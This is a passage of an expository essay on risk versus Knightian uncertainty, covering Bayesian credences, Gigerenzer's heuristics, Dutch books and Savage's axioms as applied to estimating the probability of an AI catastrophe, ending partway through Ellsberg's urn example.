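# Risk, Uncertainty and the Use of Probabilities for Unprecedented AI Catastrophe

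## Risk, uncertainty and the two positions

Economists speak of *risk* when a person knows all the possible outcomes and knows, or can reliably estimate, the probability of each, as in a lottery. They speak of *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, when nobody knows the probabilities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the term more broadly, to include situations in which nobody can list the outcomes either.

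The distinction between risk and uncertainty matters to the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Writers on the subject often give such a catastrophe a probability, such as 1, 10 or 50 percent. Because none has ever happened, the number can't be based on an observed frequency, and people disagree about whether it means anything. Rationalists, the community of writers around the forum LessWrong who shaped early writing on AI risk, hold that every event should get an explicit probability, including unprecedented ones. Gigerenzer holds that under uncertainty simple rules often do better than calculation. He did not develop that view with AI catastrophe in mind, and most of what people say about how it applies there is their own inference.

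### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) set out to explain why real businesses earn a profit when perfect competition would push prices down to costs and leave none. He argued that measurable hazards cannot be the reason, because a business can turn them into an ordinary expense. No one can tell which bottles of champagne will burst during production, for example, but the proportion stays nearly constant, so the producer adds the loss to the price along with labour and materials. The owner of a single building cannot do this with fire, because the building either burns or it doesn't. Insurance solves this by pooling thousands of owners, each of whom swaps an unpredictable loss for a fixed premium.

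Knight contrasted these cases with that of a manufacturer who is considering enlarging his factory. The manufacturer calculates what he can and arrives at an estimate. He cannot deduce the probability that the estimate is wrong, as he could with a perfect die, and he cannot work it out from past cases, as an insurer does with fires, because too few resemble his own. Knight proposed to use "risk" for the measurable kind and "uncertainty" for the manufacturer's kind. He wrote that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

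Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than it is usually taken to be. He admitted that nothing is absolutely unique, and that we can always form a class of similar cases if we accept a loose enough likeness. For example, one could look up how many factory extensions have succeeded, though Knight doubted that a sensible manufacturer would act on the answer.

John Maynard Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability* in the same year and explained the problem differently. He saw a probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. He thought that many of these relations have no numerical value, and that it is sometimes impossible even to say which of two is greater.

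### Randomness, ignorance and outcomes nobody listed

Writers use "uncertainty" for several conditions, and another of Knight's examples helps distinguish them. An urn holds red and black balls. One man has counted them and found three red balls for every black one, while another knows only that the urn contains both colours. Neither can say what the next draw will be. The first man faces only randomness, which philosophers call aleatory uncertainty. The second also lacks a fact that he could get by looking, and philosophers call this epistemic uncertainty. Knight conceded that if the second man had to bet, he would have to act as though the chances were even.

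Those even chances describe the man's state of mind and tell us little about the urn. A probability in this sense, a person's degree of belief, is a *credence*. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise one when evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the *prior*, the credence in H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the credence afterwards. Suppose the man learns that the urn is either mostly red, with three red balls to one black, or mostly black, with three black balls to one red. He has no reason to favour either, so his prior for mostly red is 50 percent. He draws a red ball and puts it back. A mostly red urn yields red 75 percent of the time and a mostly black one 25 percent, so his probability of drawing red was 50 percent. His new credence that the urn is mostly red is 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 75 percent.

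A more suspicious man who started at 10 percent would reach only 25 percent after applying the same rule to the same red ball. Bayes' rule does not settle which of them started in the right place, but further draws do. After twenty draws, fifteen of them red, both men are above 99.9 percent.

If the next ball is green, the man cannot calculate a new credence, because both hypotheses gave green a probability of zero and the formula requires dividing by zero. He had coped well with not knowing the proportions, but he was wrong to think he knew the colours. A careful Bayesian would reserve some credence for "something else", but would then have to say how likely a red ball is if "something else" is true, which is hard when the hypothesis has no content.

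In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) uses *ambiguity* for situations where people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, as with a slot machine of undisclosed bias, and he accepts that subjective probabilities help there. He reserves "uncertainty" for cases where not all the possible outcomes are known, and argues that nobody can then meaningfully construct a probability distribution, even a subjective one. He used the term more broadly in an earlier paper, *Heuristics are Tools for Uncertainty* (Mousavi and Gigerenzer, 2017), which counted a situation as uncertain if the options, the consequences or the probabilities were unknown. Under that definition, ambiguity is one part of uncertainty. Knight himself mentioned unforeseen outcomes only in passing, remarking that some occurrences are so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as bad judgment.

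The disagreement is substantive. Someone who puts 10 percent on an AI catastrophe may know the possible outcomes and be guessing how likely each one is, like the man guessing at proportions, and even Gigerenzer's later scheme allows a probability in that case. But they may also have missed a possible outcome entirely, like the man who has never thought of green.

### Heuristics and ecological rationality

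If probability theory fails in some situations, people still need a way to make decisions in them. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon suggested a method that needs no probabilities, which he called satisficing. The decision-maker sets a level that would be good enough, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. Neth and Gigerenzer built on Simon's work in *Heuristics* (2015) and sorted decisions into three realms.

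| Realm | What the person knows | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | All options and their consequences | Logic |
| Risk | All options and consequences, with reliable estimates of the probabilities | Probability theory and statistics |
| Uncertainty | Only some of the options, consequences or probabilities | Heuristics that fit the environment |

A *heuristic* is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. Neth and Gigerenzer add that the resulting decisions are accurate and robust, which makes heuristics successful by definition. It seems better to leave that out and ask in each case whether the rule works. Neth and Gigerenzer themselves say that whether a heuristic reduces accuracy is an empirical question.

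Their simplest example is the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognises only one of two things infers that it is the larger. When asked whether Detroit or Milwaukee has more inhabitants, about 60 percent of a sample of people in the United States correctly chose Detroit, compared with 80 to 90 percent of British and German respondents. Many of the Europeans had never heard of Milwaukee, so they could use the rule. Most Americans have heard of both cities and have to rely on whatever else they remember.

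The rule works because large cities tend to become famous, but it wouldn't help someone guess which of the two has colder winters. This dependence on circumstances motivates *ecological rationality*, the view that a rule is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which someone uses it. Mousavi and Gigerenzer say that heuristics are neither good nor bad in themselves, and they measure fit by how well a rule succeeds. Most decision theorists use a different standard, *coherence*, which requires a person's beliefs and choices to agree with each other under the axioms of probability and rational choice. A person can meet either standard without meeting the other, since someone who is perfectly coherent might be wrong about everything, while someone who occasionally contradicts himself might still do well.

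### The two positions

Gigerenzer accepts probability theory under risk but objects to using it in open-ended situations. To calculate the best action in such a situation, someone first has to replace it with a model that has a closed list of outcomes (a "small world", in the statistician Leonard Savage's phrase) and then hope that the answer carries over, which it often doesn't. Neth and Gigerenzer cite the value-at-risk calculations that large banks use to estimate potential losses, which by their account missed every crisis. Mousavi and Gigerenzer recall that the economist Robert Lucas announced in 2003, five years before the financial crisis, that his profession had solved the problem of preventing depressions. On this view, a precise model of the wrong world is worse than no model because it makes people confident. Bayes' rule has a similar weakness, since it needs a past that resembles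 the future. In an example Gigerenzer borrows from the essayist Nassim Taleb, a turkey has better grounds to trust the farmer each day he feeds it, so its trust is highest on the day before the slaughter. A simple rule relies on fewer assumptions, so fewer can fail when the world changes. Gigerenzer doesn't object to people putting a subjective probability on a singular event, but he rejects a norm that requires everyone to do so.

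The rationalist case starts from the fact that people have to act despite uncertainty. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that a government values at a loss of $10 trillion. If the government weighs money in proportion to the amount and still declines to pay, it has acted as though the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000, even if its ministers say the future is unknowable. Leaving that estimate unstated only shields it from criticism. Once someone states a probability, others can compare it with that person's other beliefs and ask what evidence would change it. When enough of the person's forecasts have come due, they can also check *calibration*, meaning whether the events to which the person gave 10 percent happened about one time in ten. An estimate can be vague, badly founded and likely to change next week, and still be more useful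 than no estimate.

Some of Knight's arguments count against opponents of this view. He wrote that the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct when only an individual case is at issue. He found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any case as wholly isolated, except a decision with a whole fortune or a life at stake. A decision about human survival would seem to fit that exception, though this is an inference and Knight was writing about businessmen. He also noted that where similar situations are lacking, one can group the same person's past decisions instead and assess that person's judgment, as people do when they score a forecaster's record.

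Milton Friedman, a later Chicago economist, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty altogether. He said, in a passage that Gigerenzer quotes and disputes, that we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event. That is a proposal about how to model behaviour, so the rationalist claim about what people ought to do needs separate arguments.

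### What Gigerenzer has said about AI catastrophe

Gigerenzer has said little about AI catastrophe, and most of it in passing. *From the Page* (Gigerenzer, 2025), an excerpt from his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, mentions "the fiction of a superintelligence" while discussing government by algorithm and the surveillance that goes with it. He wants neither hype nor "technophobic panic", and recalls doctors who warned that railway passengers would suffocate and critics who feared that radio would harm children.

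His interviews have the same emphasis. In the notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, the host says he considers the dumbing-down of people and their loss of autonomy a deeper risk than an AI takeover. The announcement of EconTalk's *Gerd Gigerenzer on How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* mentions manipulation by people who use AI for their own ends. In *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*, Nahai (2026) interviewed him for an hour on topics including technological paternalism, predictive policing and deep fakes, and none of her chapter headings is about catastrophe or extinction.

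In these remarks, he does not apply his own framework to the question or argue that the outcomes of advanced AI are too open for probabilities, although a reader of *The rationality wars* could easily draw that conclusion. Calling superintelligence a fiction is closer to giving it a very low probability, and a rationalist would want to know how low. The trains and the radio serve as a *reference class*, a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. The set is selective, because it leaves out technologies that people feared with good reason.

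### Why the case is hard for both

It can still be possible to calculate the risk of an event that has no precedent. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the blast might set the atmosphere on fire. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that Hans Bethe had calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. He had no statistics, but he had equations for the process. Nobody has equations for how a society would use machines more capable than its members, or for how those machines would behave.

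No AI catastrophe has happened, so any reference class has to be built from loose analogies. Suppose someone gives even credence to a 10 percent and a 0.1 percent annual chance of catastrophe. After one uneventful year, Bayes' rule lowers their credence in the higher figure only from 50 to about 47 percent. The men with the urn came to agree because they could keep drawing, but people who disagree about AI catastrophe learn very little from each uneventful year, and a catastrophe might leave no one alive to learn from it. Finally, as with the green ball, no one can list all the ways a catastrophe could happen, or be sure that a list of ten covers most of them.

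These features weaken the main appeal of the rationalist position, which is that stated probabilities can be checked against outcomes. A person can state a credence in catastrophe, but no series of outcomes will show whether it was a good one. The same features also weaken Gigerenzer's position, though his followers mention this less often. Ecological rationality relies on observed success, since people learn that a rule fits an environment by trying it there. Researchers can test a rule for spotting weak banks on banks that have already failed, but nobody can test a rule for avoiding human extinction that way, so calling such a rule "robust" is a judgment without a track record to support it.

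### Two questions about AI

Much of the public argument fails to separate the question of when AI will reach a given ability from the question of whether it will then cause a catastrophe. An answer to the first question is called an *AI timeline*. Some timeline questions resolve, which is forecasters' term for being settled by events under rules agreed beforehand. An example is whether a model will reach a certain score on a certain test by the end of a certain year. Vaguer milestones such as "human-level intelligence" are hard to resolve because people can keep disputing whether AI has reached them. For the catastrophe question, there is no record to check forecasts against.

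*Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how experts and the public perceive the danger, includes in its abstract a projection that AI would reach human-level intelligence within roughly two decades. It also reports that people perceive a greater risk of world catastrophe or extinction from it than from other existential threats. The projection can eventually be checked, at least roughly, against what happens, but the survey finding shows only what people believe, not whether they are right.

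If a catastrophe requires a certain level of ability, its probability by some date is the probability that AI reaches that level by then, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe by that date if it does. Someone who puts 80 percent on the ability and 10 percent on catastrophe given the ability must therefore accept 8 percent overall. Fast progress on tests might raise the first estimate to 95 percent, but the total would rise only to 9.5 percent. The larger disagreements are about the second estimate, which another careful person might put at 1 percent or 50 percent, and a good record of forecasting test scores doesn't directly show which is right.

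## Must every uncertain event have a probability?

Someone asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe could decline to give one. Many rationalists consider that a mistake, and there are formal arguments for their view. Those arguments make a strong case that a person's probabilities should be consistent with one another. It is harder to show from this that everyone should have a probability for every uncertain event.

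### The Dutch book

In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to infer people's beliefs from the bets they will accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain should be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $60. Now suppose he also has a credence of 0.6 that it will stay dry, and a bookmaker sells him a ticket on each outcome for $60.

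| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, bought for $60 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Ticket on dry weather, bought for $60 | −$60 | +$40 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 |

He has paid $120 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $100, so he loses $20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. If his credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for $80, and he would have to pay out $100. He avoids a sure loss only if his two credences add up to 1, and similar bets guarantee a loss if he breaks the other rules of probability. Nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences are coherent. According to those credences, every bet at a fair price has an average gain of zero, and a set of bets that loses in every case can't have an average of zero.

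The trap works only on someone who will buy and sell at the same price. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) calls it a very strong assumption that a person will always take one side or the other of any bet, and he wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if it rains and another pays $100 if it doesn't, and a cautious man will pay at most $40 for either and sell either for no less than $60. If he buys both, he spends at most $80 and collects $100. If he sells both, he takes in at least $120 and pays out $100. The bookmaker can't guarantee him a loss, even though he has no single price for the rain ticket and so no single credence in rain. He could miss a sure profit of $10 by refusing both tickets at $45 each, but he can avoid that by considering the two offers together.

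The Dutch book argument gives anyone who has a price for every bet a reason to keep those prices coherent, but it doesn't show that anyone needs a price for every bet.

### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage made a more general argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which starts from preferences of every kind. He assumed a list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and a list of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leads to being dry if it rains and to a wasted effort if it doesn't. Savage then laid down axioms for a person's preferences between acts. These three matter most here:

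- Completeness: given any two acts, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequence whenever some event fails to happen, the person's preference between them depends only on what they yield when it does happen.

The remaining axioms keep the value of a consequence separate from the likelihood of getting it, exclude people who are indifferent to everything, and allow the states to be as finely divided as necessary. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the whole set chooses as though he had a probability P for every event and a numerical value u, called utility, for every consequence, and always took the act f with the highest expected utility. For an act with a finite number of possible consequences, that is:

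EU(f) = Σ P(f yields c) × u(c), summed over the consequences c

The person's preferences determine P uniquely. Suppose someone can bet either on a particular bill becoming law this year or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, with the same prize for winning either bet. He would rather bet on the bill if 5 of the balls are red, but on the urn if 30 are. If he switches at 20, his probability for the bill is about 20 percent.

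Completeness guarantees that he switches at some point. A person who can't compare the two bets when there are between 5 and 30 red balls violates the axiom, and his preferences don't determine a single probability. Being unable to compare the bets is different from being indifferent between them, which the axiom allows. If he were indifferent between the bets at both 10 and 20 red balls, he would also have to be indifferent between having 10 red balls and having 20, and nobody who wants the prize is. Citing the theorem to prove that people should have a probability for everything is therefore close to circular, because completeness already requires them to be able to compare every pair of bets.

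Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, points out that proving what follows if someone's preferences obey certain axioms is different from recommending that people obey them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published an earlier theorem of this kind for gambles with known probabilities, made no such recommendation. Savage did recommend his axioms, but even they don't require anyone to do calculations. As Holden Karnofsky explains in Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset*, theorems like Savage's require people to act as if they had probabilities and values, but don't require them to write these down.

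### Limited reasoners who still have to act

The natural defense of completeness is that people have to choose even when they can't compare their options. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, made this case in a series of posts in 2014. He argued that "Knightian uncertainty" is a label for certain limits of the reasoner, and that ordinary probabilities can account for them.

One such limit is a failure of prediction, in which the truth is something a person never considered. Soares accepts that this happens often. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would never overlook a hypothesis, but people do, and he advises them to expect this. They can put a high credence on "something I haven't thought of", set a high value on new information, and expect their opinions to swing. For example, someone can give a 50 percent chance today that there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease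 in 70 years, and also expect to be at 20 or 80 percent in 35 years, provided they can't predict which. If they think most surprises would make a cure easier to find, they should raise their estimate now.

Soares's other limit is a failure of introspection, in which a person can't turn a vague feeling into a precise number. He would be willing to say that a certain tyrannosaur died between 66 and 67 million years ago, but would find it odd to be asked for the year. Yet if the survival of the world depended on his naming the minute of its birth, he would give his best guess. He says every decision is a bet of some sort, including a decision to wait, so nobody can avoid betting altogether.

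Soares is right that people can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't follow that each of them has a unique credence, because a choice reveals only an upper or lower limit on the probability. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a safeguard against a $10 trillion catastrophe, the government would pay $1 billion but not $1 trillion. It then acts as though the chance of catastrophe were somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. If offered the safeguard at prices in between, the government would have to answer each time, but its answers might not fit any one probability. Ministers might answer differently from one week to the next, or follow a cautious rule such as maxmin expected utility, which picks the option whose worst expected result is the least bad. Similarly, Soares would have to name a minute for the tyrannosaur, but would have no reason to prefer it to the minute before.

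A better reason to adopt a single credence is that it helps keep many decisions consistent with each other. The value of this practical advantage depends on how much harm inconsistency does.

*Risk and uncertainty*, an essay in the same tradition, argues that risk and uncertainty are the ends of a continuum. We are never certain of a probability, since someone may have swapped the fair die for a loaded one, and we are never wholly ignorant of one. Anyone asked how many people a new virus will kill would think a figure below a million more likely than one above a trillion, which exceeds the number of people alive. The essay's conclusion seems correct, and Knight half admitted it when he said that we can always find some class of similar cases. But the virus example only shows that people can rank some possibilities, not that they can give a death toll above a million a probability of 3 percent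 rather than 10 percent.

The essay also borrows an analogy from the philosopher Dominic Roser, who compares someone who discards a poorly founded probability to a pilot who closes her eyes because she can't see well. The analogy is persuasive when poor information is all there is. But a pilot flying in cloud learns to trust her instruments over her own sense of which way is up, because weak evidence can mislead people who give it too much weight. Whether guessed probabilities mislead people in this way has to be tested by experiment, because no theorem about ideal preferences can answer it.

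### Invented numbers

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), the founder of LessWrong, generally advises against making up probabilities without a decent basis for them. His example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks had put a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 on an error in the papers that showed the machine to be safe, and another 1 in 1,000 on disaster if there was such an error. Multiplying these gives a risk of at least 1 in a million.

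Yudkowsky objected to the figures, not to the worry that the papers might be wrong. "Numbers should come from numbers", he wrote, and he thought these figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative. They also made it seem that one more physics paper might bring the risk down to an acceptable level, although the doubt that "maybe the analysis is wrong" applies to every possible paper. He proposed debating instead whether to ban physics experiments whenever the arguments for their safety fall short of certainty. People who consider this general rule are more likely to remember similar past cases and to notice what else it would forbid.

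Yudkowsky accepted that his judgments were incoherent as a result. He said that a lottery with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. But he also admitted that he could not make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and expect to be wrong only about once. He would not remove the inconsistency until he could see that doing so would make him more accurate, and he compared a hasty repair to scribbling on two maps until they agree. He still held that the laws of probability govern good reasoning even when nobody can do the calculation, much as physics governs a baseball player who catches the ball without solving equations. *The Credence Assumption* (Masrani, 2021) rejects this view and treats probability as only a tool. On the collider, though, Yudkowsky's practical advice is close to Gigerenzer's.

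Scott Alexander, another prominent rationalist, wants people to give the number anyway. In his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he notes that nobody objects to saying "humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050". He argues that a percentage expresses the same kind of opinion, with a hundred gradations instead of four or five. It doesn't have to express how much the speaker knows, because we can ask about that separately. The chance of heads is 50 percent both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction, even though we know more about the fair coin. He also says that the figures from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, are well calibrated. If critics still dislike calling such a figure a "probability", he offers to call it a "shmrobability". His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 was 20 percent.

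Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. The coins don't support this. They come out at 50 percent because we have no way to tell heads from tails, whereas "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't" are quite different descriptions. Suppose this person applies the same rule to three claims: AI destroys the world before 2060, it does so between 2060 and 2100, and it doesn't do so before 2100. He gives each claim 50 percent, so a bookmaker can sell him a $100 ticket on each for a total of $150, even though only one can pay out. He can avoid this loss by picking one way of dividing up the future, but if he is totally ignorant, he has no reason to pick any particular one.

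The rest of Alexander's case still stands, since he thinks nobody is in that position. We know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. These facts help us rank AI catastrophe by likelihood against other events, but its probability could still be well above or below 20 percent. Good forecasters built their record on hundreds of questions whose outcomes are now known. In this respect, the extinction question looks more like Yudkowsky's collider than like a question about who will win an election.

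Stating a number at least makes overconfidence visible, because a number can be compared with other probabilities in a way that a word like "negligible" can't. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander discussed a suggestion by the journalist Dylan Matthews that the chance of being able to affect AI risk might be only 10⁻⁶⁷. Alexander replied that this is far less likely than one person being struck by a tornado, a meteor and a terrorist bomb in a given second while winning the lottery twice in a row.

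### Savage's small worlds

Savage did not think his theory applied to everything. He illustrated the theory with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted this with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who took the first proverb to its extreme would have to consider every possible policy for the rest of his life, in every possible state of the world, and choose one now. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", and said nobody could even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. His son Sam Savage explains in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that his father meant the axioms to identify optimal choices only in small worlds, where someone can list the possibilities.

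Gigerenzer observes that planning the picnic and planning the chess game are difficult for different reasons. Chess has fixed rules and no surprises, but it allows about 10¹²⁰ different games, so no player or machine can go through them all. With a picnic, the difficulty is that no one can list everything that might happen. AI catastrophe seems to present both problems.

One reason for Savage's restriction, according to Binmore, is that Savage's axioms concern only consistency, not accuracy. Savage valued consistency because it let people test their gut feelings, as he once had to do himself. The economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain money. But he also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an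 11 percent chance of $500,000, and the two preferences together violate the sure-thing principle. If each option is treated as a lottery with 100 tickets, 89 of the tickets in each pair pay the same whichever option he takes. In both pairs, the other 11 tickets give him a choice between $500,000 on every ticket and $2.5 million on ten tickets but nothing on one. When Savage saw this, he changed his second answer.

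On Binmore's reading, a person has to work through all his opinions in this way, for every piece of news that might arrive, before his probabilities deserve any respect. This is possible only in a small world. In a large world, something may happen that he hadn't thought through, and once he thinks about it he may reasonably change his mind in a way that Bayes' rule does not allow. Binmore gives the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 as an example.

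Gigerenzer draws a stronger conclusion, that the axioms have no authority outside small worlds, though he presents it as a conjecture. Savage was more accommodating. He said that people who cross bridges when they come to them are artificially confining their attention to a world small enough for the theory to work in. He admitted that he had no complete rules for choosing such a world and that the choice takes judgment and experience. A rationalist who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe could say that he is doing the same, but it is hard to know whether his small world leaves out something that matters.

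### "Something I haven't thought of"

Soares tries to account for omitted possibilities with a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of". Together with the hypotheses a person can name, it covers every possibility, so their probabilities can add up to 1. David Chapman objects in Meaningness' *The probability of green cheese* that the catch-all only appears to complete the list of possibilities. Someone estimating the probability of crossing a river in a rowboat can allow for a missing oar, a hole in the hull and electric eels, but the "other" category then has to cover everything else in the universe.

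As with the urn, the problem arises when new evidence comes in. Suppose someone has two theories about how advanced AI will behave, and gives each a credence of 45 percent, leaving 10 percent for "something else". Then an AI system does something strange, which had a probability of 8 percent under his first theory and 4 percent under his second. His new credences depend on how likely this behaviour was if both theories are false, and he has no way to work that out.

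| Assumed probability of the behaviour under "something else" | First theory | Second theory | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 35% | 17% | 48% |
| 100% | 23% | 12% | 65% |

His first theory is twice as credible as his second in every row, so he can still learn which of the theories he has thought of is doing better. But he can't tell whether he should now trust either. The assumption in the left-hand column would have made little difference if his theories had confidently predicted the behaviour. It matters most after a surprise, which is also when he most needs the catch-all.

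The catch-all also leaves a gap in decisions. To calculate the expected utility of a safeguard, a person needs to know what it would do in each case, including the case they haven't thought of. Restricting access to powerful AI might prevent an unforeseen catastrophe or help to cause one. Soares suggests asking how the average surprise would affect the matter. This works tolerably for an Alzheimer's cure because medicine has many past surprises to examine.

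The objection doesn't prove that a probability of AI catastrophe is meaningless. "AI will cause human extinction by 2100, or it won't" covers every possibility, even if nobody can list the ways extinction might happen. A boatman who has made it across nine times out of ten can put his chances at 90 percent without thinking of eels, because his record already includes the mishaps he didn't foresee. Chapman accepts that a regular rower's estimates may be good enough. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, so people have to add up the probabilities of the routes they can name and guess at the rest. They can still arrive at a credence, but much of it will allow for routes they haven't thought of.

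### Can anyone be coherent?

Gigerenzer also argues that coherence asks too much even of people who have listed everything. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig's *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) gives the example of a person who holds 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. To check whether these 3,000 beliefs are consistent, the person would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs. At one second per pair, this would take about 1,250 hours, or 156 eight-hour days, rather than the more than six years of such days that the paper reports. A computer would do it in moments.

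The stronger version of the argument is that checking beliefs in pairs can miss a contradiction. Any two of "the door or the window is open", "the door is shut" and "the window is shut" can be true together, but all three can't. With 50 yes-or-no beliefs there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of true and false, more than a million billion. Good algorithms can often avoid trying them all, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that with every known method, the time needed for the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the number of beliefs. Gigerenzer cites proofs that checking probabilities in large networks of beliefs, or even approximating them, is also NP-hard. He infers that no mind or machine can do what axiomatic rationality requires.

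Rationalists largely accept the premise. Yudkowsky wrote that even a superintelligence probably couldn't do some calculations, and *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a critique from within the rationalist community, makes the related point that following the axioms of probability requires knowing every logical implication of one's beliefs. But a standard can be useful even if nobody can fully meet it, just as it is worth correcting the errors we find in a long book even though we can't remove them all. Some incoherence is easy to spot, such as giving a probability of 0.6 both to an event happening and to it not happening. The computational results count against a duty to be coherent about everything, but they have little bearing on whether someone can state a credence in one event and check it against a few others.

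### What incoherence costs

If coherence is valuable because it protects people from losses, there should be evidence that incoherent people suffer such losses. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for this evidence. They looked first for money pumps, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap in an endless cycle. They then looked at other violations of coherence, and finally asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional society's mailing list for examples they had missed.

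| Where they looked | What they examined | Evidence of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive preferences | 107 articles | No case of a person becoming a money pump |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 articles | Four tested for costs, and the reversals or their costs fell once people had lost money by them |
| Framing effects (different answers to logically equivalent questions) | Several searches, covering hundreds of studies | A few negotiation studies with indirect signs of cost |
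| Choices that change when someone adds an irrelevant option | 200 publications | None |
| Survey of researchers | 10 suggested studies | One worth a closer look, on inconsistent bets |

In a typical preference reversal, a person prefers lottery A to lottery B but asks a higher price for B, for example $5 for B and $3 for A. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving them $2 poorer. When experimenters repeatedly put people through similar trades, most people stopped reversing their preferences. In one experiment, reversals fell from 33 percent of choices to under 5 percent after nine rounds. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants had stopped after three rounds.

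Arkes and colleagues state that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. They write that many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, and that others may have looked for costs, found none and failed to get the result published. They also searched for the term "Dutch book" only in combination with words for transitive or intransitive preferences, so they did not search systematically for studies of people who lose money through incoherent probabilities. The study that a researcher brought to their attention was about such losses. Its participants placed hypothetical bets that treated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, and an older experiment had found similar behaviour with real money. The review says that these two studies come as close as any to showing a cost.

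The review also gives an example of how coherence differs from accuracy. Someone who is 99 percent sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1 percent sure that it does, is coherent. The review cites an estimate that a similar belief in the South African government led to some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that HIV causes AIDS, and 1 percent sure that it does not, is incoherent but would have started the treatment.

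Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested whether people with consistent beliefs also have accurate ones. They asked male academics, nearly all of them economists, about the PSA test for prostate cancer, and compared the consistency of each man's estimates with their accuracy. The correlation was about zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is good evidence that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, which few rationalists would dispute. It is weaker evidence about the quality of decisions, because the men's beliefs about the test, accurate or not, did not explain who had taken it.

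The review's most encouraging results are the hardest to apply to a catastrophe. People in the experiments stopped reversing their preferences because they lost small sums and could try again. A government with incoherent views on extinction cannot learn this way. The lack of documented money pumps is therefore weak evidence about rare decisions with very high stakes. But for the same reason, nobody has evidence that coherent people make such decisions better.

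Incoherence can also waste money even when no bookmaker exploits it. Suppose a government pays $1 billion for a safeguard that it believes will cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It then refuses to pay $100 million for another that it believes would cut the risk by the same amount, because officials described the first as preventing deaths and the second as slightly improving an already high chance of survival. By comparing explicit probabilities, officials could have seen that the same protection was available for a tenth of the price. But the comparison is only as reliable as the two estimates. If the cheaper safeguard doesn't work, a government that bought it instead would save $900 million and get no protection.

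## Ways to express ignorance without a single number

A person who can't honestly give a single probability for an event can still use numbers. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have developed ways to state a range, or to report how much evidence there is separately from which way it points. These methods let people express more ignorance than a single credence does, but they have drawbacks, some of which appear in very simple bets.

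### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow, but the player doesn't know how many are of each colour. The player chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D. Each bet depends on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
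|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

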